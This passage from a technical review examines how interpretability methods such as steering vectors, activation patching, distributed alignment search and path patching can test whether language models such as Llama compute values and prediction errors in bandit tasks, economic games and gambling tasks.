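It is also unclear how a value signal should affect the choice in this task. Pleasure is paired with 2 and pain with 3, so making the outcome more pleasant should favour 2 in a pleasure prompt and 3 in a pain prompt. An average over both kinds of prompt mixes these two predictions. Because of the same pairing, the direction may also partly represent which digit the sentence names.

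Patching had almost no effect on the margin. Replacing the activity at layer 15 with the average from one kind of prompt left the margin at exactly 1.25, and removing only the component along the pleasure direction lowered it by 0.125. Swapping single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) produced differences of at most 0.063. All the reported margins are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the model ran at low numerical precision, so the smallest changes could be rounding errors.

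### Gifts in economic games

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. Llama 3.1 8B gave away 49.1% on average when the prompt called it "generous" and 22.1% when it called it "selfish". The researchers selected 2,048 sparse autoencoder features that separated these two prompts and kept the same sign across eight rewordings.

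They then copied feature activations from one prompt into the other. The effect came mainly from 328 features that were relatively more active on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Under the generous prompt, giving those features their "selfish" activations reduced the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to 328 other candidate features, chosen at random, reduced it by 0.6 points. The random set is a better control than the least correlated feature because both sets passed the same first selection.

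To steer the model, the researchers combined the feature differences into one vector per layer and added it while the model answered a prompt that mentioned neither trait. Adding the vector moved gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The same vector also affected choices in other games. In the Trust Game, where a player invests money that a partner may or may not share back, the average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% when the vector was added and fell to 2.8% when it was subtracted. The vector barely changed the model's answers to three short numerical puzzles, so it does not just raise or lower every number the model writes.

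Adding the steering vector once changes the features by as much as they differ between the two prompts, which gives a natural unit for steering strength. But the researchers added the vector in many layers, and the change in each layer carries over to the next, so the total change may have exceeded that difference.

The vector came from the words "generous" and "selfish", and it could represent an instruction to act a certain way instead of the value of each possible gift. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the Dictator Game in which each unit given was worth a quarter of a unit or four units to the other player. They tested only the direction in which gifts shifted, but a fitted model with a weight on the other player's earnings could have predicted how much the same change in that weight should alter gifts in each version.

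### Wagers at a slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using a bandit task. Language models started with 100 dollars and chose in each round whether to bet on a slot machine or stop. The machine paid three times the stake with a probability of 0.3, so the average bet lost 10%. An early version of the study reported 441 sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B that, when patched, changed how often the model stopped or went bankrupt.

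A later version compares three directions in Llama and in Gemma-2-9B. The first is the average activity in high-betting rounds minus the average in low-betting rounds. The researchers sorted rounds by the share of the balance that the model bet, after removing what the balance and the round number could predict. The second direction comes from a linear readout of 200 sparse autoencoder features that predicted betting. The third tracks the remaining balance.

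The researchers added each direction in six consecutive layers, at every token of the prompt and the reply. They varied the strength from −3 to 3, where one unit was 3% of the typical length of the activity vector, and tested every strength on the same 200 game states. In Gemma, they also added 20 random directions of equal size to measure the effect of an arbitrary push.

| Direction, in Gemma | Change in share bet per unit added | Distance from the random average, in standard deviations | Change in share bet after removal |
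|---|---|---|---|
| Built from bets | +0.046 | 4.42 | −0.037 |
| Autoencoder readout | +0.008 | 0.76 | −0.003 |
| Balance | +0.007 | 0.65 | +0.046 |

Only the direction built from bets could both raise and lower betting. In Llama, removing it lowered the average share bet from 0.211 to 0.159, and adding it at full strength raised betting much more than adding five random directions did. If the direction is a graded signal, removing half of it should have about half the effect. It did in Llama, where the share fell to 0.185, but in Gemma removing half lowered betting as much as removing all of it.

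The autoencoder readout explained about 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma's betting at layer 22, but adding it at that layer or in the six-layer window had no effect. When the researchers fitted the same target to the raw activity instead, adding the resulting direction raised betting from 0.034 at a strength of −2 to 0.206 at 3, though they did not compare it with random directions. In a search for prediction errors, a high correlation like the one in Llama 3 70B therefore doesn't guarantee that steering along the feature will work.

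Lee and colleagues also tried to transfer the effect of one prompt to another. Gemma bet 21.6% of its balance when instructed to reach a target and 5.1% otherwise. Copying layer 22 activity from the prompt with the target into the prompt without it raised the bet to only 6.8% to 8.1%, even when they copied the activity at every position. One possible reason is that Gemma generated its bet over several tokens, while the earlier layers kept processing the prompt without the target.

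A test of values should copy two strengths of this design. The researchers evaluated the edits on 500 games they had not used to build the direction, and they fixed the expected sign of each effect before testing transfer between gambling tasks. Seven of the ten main combinations in Gemma moved as predicted, one fewer than the researchers required for a pass. All three failures were in a task where the model already bet 82% of the time and had little room to bet more often.

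Strong steering also made some replies unreadable. For Llama's slot-machine game, the researchers accepted any strength at which at least half the replies contained a wager, so the replies that did may not be typical. The larger problem for identifying values is that the direction came from sorting rounds by bet size, so it may represent an intention to bet more rather than a higher value for betting. The study has no fitted value or softmax sensitivity that could distinguish the two.

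The only attempt in an ordinary bandit task is *Can LLMs Understand Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks?*, an exploratory student poster by Cohen, Malhotra and Hayes from Binghamton University. A classifier could detect from Llama 3 8B's activity whether the prompt showed a history of greedy choices, but steering along the difference in activity between greedy and other histories did not make the model's choices greedier. The poster used average rewards from computer-generated histories as its values, rather than values from a cognitive model fitted to Llama's choices.

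### When patching a direction misleads

Patching can change a choice exactly as predicted and still identify the wrong signal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when patching changes activity along only one or a few directions.

Suppose activity along a direction $u$ is 1 when machine B has a high value and −1 when it has a low one, but no later block reads $u$. Along another direction, $w$, activity is always 0 in ordinary runs, although later blocks would respond if it changed. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A researcher copies the activity along $v = (u + w)/\sqrt{2}$ from a high-value run into a low-value run. This adds

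$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) v = u + w$$

to the activity. The part along $u$ goes from −1 to 0, which has no effect. The part along $w$ goes from 0 to 1, which changes the choice. The model now acts as if B had a high value, although neither direction carries that value to the choice in ordinary runs.

Patching $u$ and $w$ separately reveals the problem, because neither patch has an effect on its own. No later block reads $u$, and $w$ is the same in both runs. Checking the whole vector's length could easily miss the change, because the change affects so few of the vector's dimensions. The risk is greatest when researchers train a direction to change behaviour as much as possible, because the trained direction can come to include $w$. Steering carries a similar risk, as it can add activity along $w$ even without a difference between two runs.

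Makelov, Lange and Nanda found such cases in language models on tasks that involved names and facts. They did not reject the method, and they showed a case where patching a direction agreed with an earlier analysis of how the model worked. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition was too broad and could count sensible explanations as illusions. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their directions.

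The reply is strong because a signal that a network uses will seldom lie exactly along the direction that later blocks read. Part of the signal will then have no effect, just like $u$, but this doesn't make the explanation wrong. The deciding test for a value feature is whether activation along the part of its direction that changes the choice also tracks the fitted value in unaltered runs.

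## From a feature that matters to the algorithm that runs

Suppose a feature in Llama tracks the prediction error, and changing the feature shifts later choices by the predicted amount. Llama then relies on something like a prediction error, but it may not be doing temporal-difference learning. In the four-round example with rewards 1, 0, 1, 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the errors are 1, −0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Their sum is 1.625, and multiplying it by the learning rate gives the final value, 0.8125. A network could therefore calculate each expectation directly from the earlier payouts, subtract it from the next payout to get the error, and add up all the errors just before the choice, without updating a value after each round as temporal-difference learning does.

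### Four algorithms and where to look for them

Textbook temporal-difference learning keeps a running value. When machine B pays, the network retrieves B's old value from the token of B's previous payout, computes the prediction error and stores the new value at the token of the current payout. The update at B's next payout starts from that stored value.

An attention layer can get the same value without computing prediction errors, because the value is a weighted average of past rewards. Attention gives each earlier token a score $s$ and a weight proportional to $e^s$. If the score drops by a fixed amount with each later play of B, the weights shrink by a constant factor, as they do in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. For a learning rate of 0.5, the drop is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per play. The network must also match each payout to its machine. Demircan and colleagues ask whether the signals they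 found could come from *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Matching payouts to machines requires a similar operation.

The network could also go over the whole history several times, once per layer. It would start with a rough estimate of the values, compute an error for every past round at once, and use those errors to improve the estimate in the next layer.

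Finally, a learner can do without values. It can keep a preference for each machine and change the chosen machine's preference by $\alpha(r - \bar r)$ after each payout, where $\bar r$ is the average payout over all machines. Suppose B has averaged 0.8, K 0.2, and the overall average is 0.5. If K now pays 0.5, the prediction error is 0.3 but $r - \bar r$ is 0. This difference would be hard to see in a player who nearly always picks B, because the overall average would be close to B's. An even simpler learner would copy earlier choices that paid well. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that learning from raw records of actions and rewards in a prompt is closer to ordinary learning from examples than to reinforcement learning.

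| Algorithm | Quantities it needs | Tokens | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running updates | Old value, error, new value | Each payout or new state | Each update of a value comes at least one block after the last |
| Average by attention | Payouts matched to machines, and weights that fade with age | Payouts, then the token before the choice | The same few blocks in every round |
| Repeated passes | Errors for the whole history, and a current estimate | Errors at past payouts, estimate before the choice | Both change from block to block |
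| Preferences without values | Payout minus the overall average, and a preference for each machine | Payouts, then the token before the choice | A few blocks if the changes are simply added up |

The final activity sets each option's score directly, as *OLIVIA* (2026) also notes, so every algorithm in the table has to end in something like a preference. Finding preferences in the last block would therefore not favour the value-free learner, and evidence that distinguishes the algorithms has to come from earlier blocks.

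### How many updates fit into one pass

Each update that depends on the previous one must happen in a later block, because a token can read only what earlier tokens held when they entered the current block. If the token for round 5 computes a new value in block 20, the token for round 6 cannot use it before block 21. Storing the activity of earlier tokens saves computation but doesn't remove this limit. Llama 3 70B has 80 blocks, so it can make at most about 80 such updates in sequence and cannot have carried out all 200 in order after 200 plays of the same machine.

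This limit does not rule out running updates in the two-step task. The 30 episodes contain 60 choices, but each episode adds at most one link to the chain. The value of going left depends on the apple state's value before the episode, so both of the episode's updates can happen at the same depth. A chain of 30 would fit into 80 blocks, and even into the 34 blocks up to the best error feature, if each update took one block and everything else took at most four.

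Because the fit is so tight, the errors of late episodes should appear in later blocks than those of early episodes if Llama updates values one at a time. Researchers could check this. A feature in block 15 that accurately tracked the errors of episode 25 would mean Llama had got its values some other way. Demircan and colleagues report the best correlation in each block, which does not show whether the match moves to later blocks as the game goes on.

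A transformer can avoid the long chain of updates. Averaging by attention takes the same few steps for 10 payouts or 200. The network could also merge updates in pairs. An update multiplies the old value by $1-\alpha$ and adds $\alpha r$, so two updates in a row multiply it by $(1-\alpha)^2$ and add $\alpha(1-\alpha)r_1 + \alpha r_2$, which has the same form. Merging pairs, then pairs of pairs, reduces 200 updates to one in eight rounds. Merging works this way for bandits, but in a multi-step task each Q-learning update takes the maximum of several values, so the updates can't be merged this simply.

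Written reasoning removes the limit because every word the model writes re-enters the network at the first block, so a result from the last block can start a new computation. If the model writes "B is now worth about 0.6" after each round, it can compute the next update from that number, and 200 updates take 200 such sentences. Without written reasoning, a model that plays a bandit still feeds its choices back into the prompt, but each choice is a single letter, which carries very little information about a running value.

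Researchers can also easily test whether the model uses the written values. With a learning rate of 0.3, 70% of the old value carries over, so changing a value in the text from 0.6 to 0.3 should lower the next value by 0.21. If the next value doesn't change, the model is getting its values from the record rather than from the written number.

### Temporal-difference learning, one layer at a time

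*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact construction of the repeated-passes algorithm in a simplified transformer that estimates a state's value from a record of transitions. Each transition is a column of numbers containing a description $\phi_j$ of the current state, a discounted description $\gamma\phi_{j+1}$ of the next state, and the reward $R_{j+1}$. A last column describes the state whose value the network should estimate.

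The value of a state is $w^\top\phi$, where $w$ is a list of weights that starts at zero. The network never stores $w$ explicitly. Instead, each layer changes the bottom number of every column. It follows from the construction that after $l$ layers, the bottom number in the column for transition $j$ is

$$\delta_j^{(l)} = R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top \phi_j$$

This is the prediction error under the current weights. The bottom number in the last column is $-w_l^\top\phi$, the estimated value with a minus sign. The next layer acts as if it had updated the weights with all $n$ errors at once,

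$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_j \delta_j^{(l)}\phi_j$$

so a network with 15 layers makes 15 passes over the record.

For a single slot machine with rewards 1, 0, 1, 1 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the passes go as follows:

| Layers completed | Value | Error at each payout of 1 | Error at the payout of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.438 | −0.563 |
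| 3 | 0.656 | 0.344 | −0.656 |

The same token starts out holding the plain reward, and what it holds gets closer to a prediction error with each layer. If we searched for the error of a learner that updates after every payout, which is 0.375 for the last payout, we would find rough matches in several layers but no exact match.

The value approaches 0.75, the plain average, because each pass weights all rounds equally. Moving the 0 to the end would not change this value, but the Rescorla-Wagner value would fall from 0.8125 to 0.4375. In a multi-step task, each pass carries value back by one transition, so the number of layers needed depends on the distance to the reward and the accuracy required, not on the length of the record in itself. Eighty blocks would allow plenty of passes for a 5 by 5 grid.

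Wang and colleagues also showed that training can produce this solution. They trained a three-layer network on 4,000 randomly generated tasks, only to estimate values well. The layers shared the same parameters, all of which were free to change. The learned parameters closely matched the construction. They reached the same overall conclusion with standard softmax attention. But temporal-difference learning did not emerge when either the transitions or the state descriptions were the same in every task.

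These results make temporal-difference learning in Llama more plausible, but they are only indirect evidence. Llama was trained to predict text, not to estimate values over thousands of small decision problems. It also could not run this construction unchanged, because each column in the construction can use information from later columns, while Llama's tokens can use information only from earlier ones. The error at round 3 therefore could not depend on round 4. Llama would also first have to collect each state, next state and reward from separate words. Demircan and colleagues suggest that temporal-difference learning might help with next-word prediction by giving the model a more general picture of a task. It could develop during pretraining for that reason, but a weighted average or a map of the task could help in the same way.

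### A trained transformer that does something else

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found a different solution in a three-layer transformer trained on 5 by 5 grids and branching mazes. The network received a record of exploration in a new environment and had to output the best move from a given place. In the grids, it earned close to the maximum reward after the reward had appeared once in the record, and did much better than two Q-learning programs trained on the same record. It also took shortcuts, often through squares absent from the record, in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a random policy.

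A linear probe could recover the value of each square accurately, which would usually count as a sign of value learning, but the probe worked better when Fang and Rajan defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of by the moves the network could make. In the mazes, the probe was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the network from far away.

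Fang and Rajan then blocked the final token's attention to selected parts of the record, one layer at a time. The network could still choose correctly when it couldn't attend to entries about the places between its position and the goal, so it was not tracing a path when it chose. In the grids, performance dropped only when they blocked layer 2's attention to entries about places near the current position or near the goal. By that layer, a probe could also recover the direction to the goal. They conclude that the network builds a map from the record, computes the angle to the goal and moves that way.

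The maze solution relies on computation done before the final token. Only 6 of the 127 places in the test maze require a turn left or right, and everywhere else the best move is back towards the root. While processing the record, the network seems to mark the transitions on the route from the root to the reward. At the choice, it looks up the current place and takes the marked turn, or goes back if there is none. Limiting the last layer's attention to transitions involving the current place did not affect the output.

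Fang and Rajan's network probably differs from Wang and colleagues' largely because of training. Wang and colleagues' network had to output values, while Fang and Rajan's had to output the best action, which did not require using values. Llama's task in the grid world, predicting an agent's next move, is closer to Fang and Rajan's. Their network is tiny and was never trained on text, so its solutions may not apply to Llama, but it shows that a network can have decodable values and make good choices without choosing by value.

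### Swapping a variable between two runs

*Causal abstraction* tests whether a network implements a whole algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables that depend on one another. The network counts as implementing it if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activity in the network.

With a softmax sensitivity of 3, a base bandit prompt in which B is worth 0.4 and K is worth 0.6 gives log-odds of −0.6 for choosing B. A source prompt in which B is worth 0.7 and K is worth 0.9 gives the same log-odds. Replacing B's value in the base run with its value from the source makes B worth 0.7 while K is still worth 0.6. The algorithm then predicts log-odds of 0.3, which favors B, although both original prompts favor K. If Llama stored only a preference between the machines, that preference would be the same in both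 runs, and swapping it would change nothing.

The researcher still has to find where B's value is. *Distributed alignment search*, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns this by gradient descent. It rotates the activity vector with a matrix $R$, assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable, and leaves the remaining coordinates for everything else. If $D$ selects the coordinates for B's value, the swapped activity is

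$$h' = R^\top\left[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

Training adjusts $R$ until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The usual score is the share of new swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used a version of this method that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, and applied it to the language model Alpaca. For a bandit, comparing log-odds would be a stricter test than comparing choices, because many wrong values still lead to the right choice.

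A high score does not show which algorithm produced the variable. A model could update B's value after each payout or use attention to average the past payouts. Both methods leave B's value at the token before the choice, so swapping that value cannot distinguish them. The variable may also be made of simpler ones. The 2023 paper that introduced the method reported a perfect match for a variable encoding whether one word's meaning entails another's, but the matched representation could then be broken down into the identities of the two words. Similarly, a "value" might be several separate payouts that later blocks add up.

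### When the mapping does the work

Choosing a rotation means making an assumption about how the network stores information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such an assumption, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof requires that the possible inputs are countable, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can produce every output, and the network is large enough to hold the algorithm.

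Roughly, if the activity still identifies the whole prompt, a flexible enough map can identify both prompts, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce an activity vector that leads to that answer. The map then runs the algorithm, and the network only outputs the result.

In practice, nonlinear maps succeeded beyond what the proof guarantees. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the language model has to name Juana. The maps scored almost perfectly on models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and also succeeded on trained models too small to have learned it. Linear maps did this much less, and their scores rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned some of the task.

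*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that implementing an algorithm in this minimal sense is not enough to explain behaviour. A good explanation should predict the system's behaviour on inputs that were not used to find the mapping. If a model compares a price with two limits, for example, an explanation found with one currency should hold for another. One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this argument, because their nonlinear maps failed on test sentences containing names absent from training. A map for bandit values should likewise work with new machine letters, payoff rates and wordings.

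Restricting the search to linear maps helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a linear map can combine two causally unrelated directions, one that separates inputs and one that steers the output. The first might distinguish "man" from "woman", even if the network never uses it to choose a verb, and the second might make the next verb singular or plural. Combining them can make the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number, which is false in English and in the model. The team found such features in pretrained models in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In a bandit, a map could combine a direction for "B paid last time" with one that favours the answer "B", and the result would pass for B's value in many swaps. Varying B's older payouts while keeping its last one fixed would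 expose this.

### A test for running updates against averaging

A model that updates a running estimate carries information about an old payout from one payout to the next until the choice, whereas a model that averages past payouts by attention reads the old payout directly when it chooses. Demircan and colleagues suggest tracing these routes with *path patching*, which replaces only what one group of tokens reads from another.

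Suppose a model has played B four times and received 1, 0, 1 and 1. The researcher makes a second prompt in which the second payout is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, B's value rises from 0.8125 to 0.9375, and with a softmax sensitivity of 3, the log-odds of choosing B rise by 0.375. The researcher then runs the original prompt but lets only some of the later tokens read round 2 from the second prompt, in every block:

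| Tokens that read the changed payout | Running updates | Average by attention |
|---|---|---|
| All later tokens | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Only those of round 3 | +0.375 | 0 |
| All later tokens except those of round 3 | 0 | +0.375 |

The middle row shows yet another result for repeated passes. Round 3 would start with a higher value for B, so its error would shrink and B would become slightly less attractive. If Llama mixes methods, the 0.375 should be split between the last two rows. The researcher could then repeat the test with longer histories to see whether the share for running updates falls as the chain's length approaches the number of blocks.
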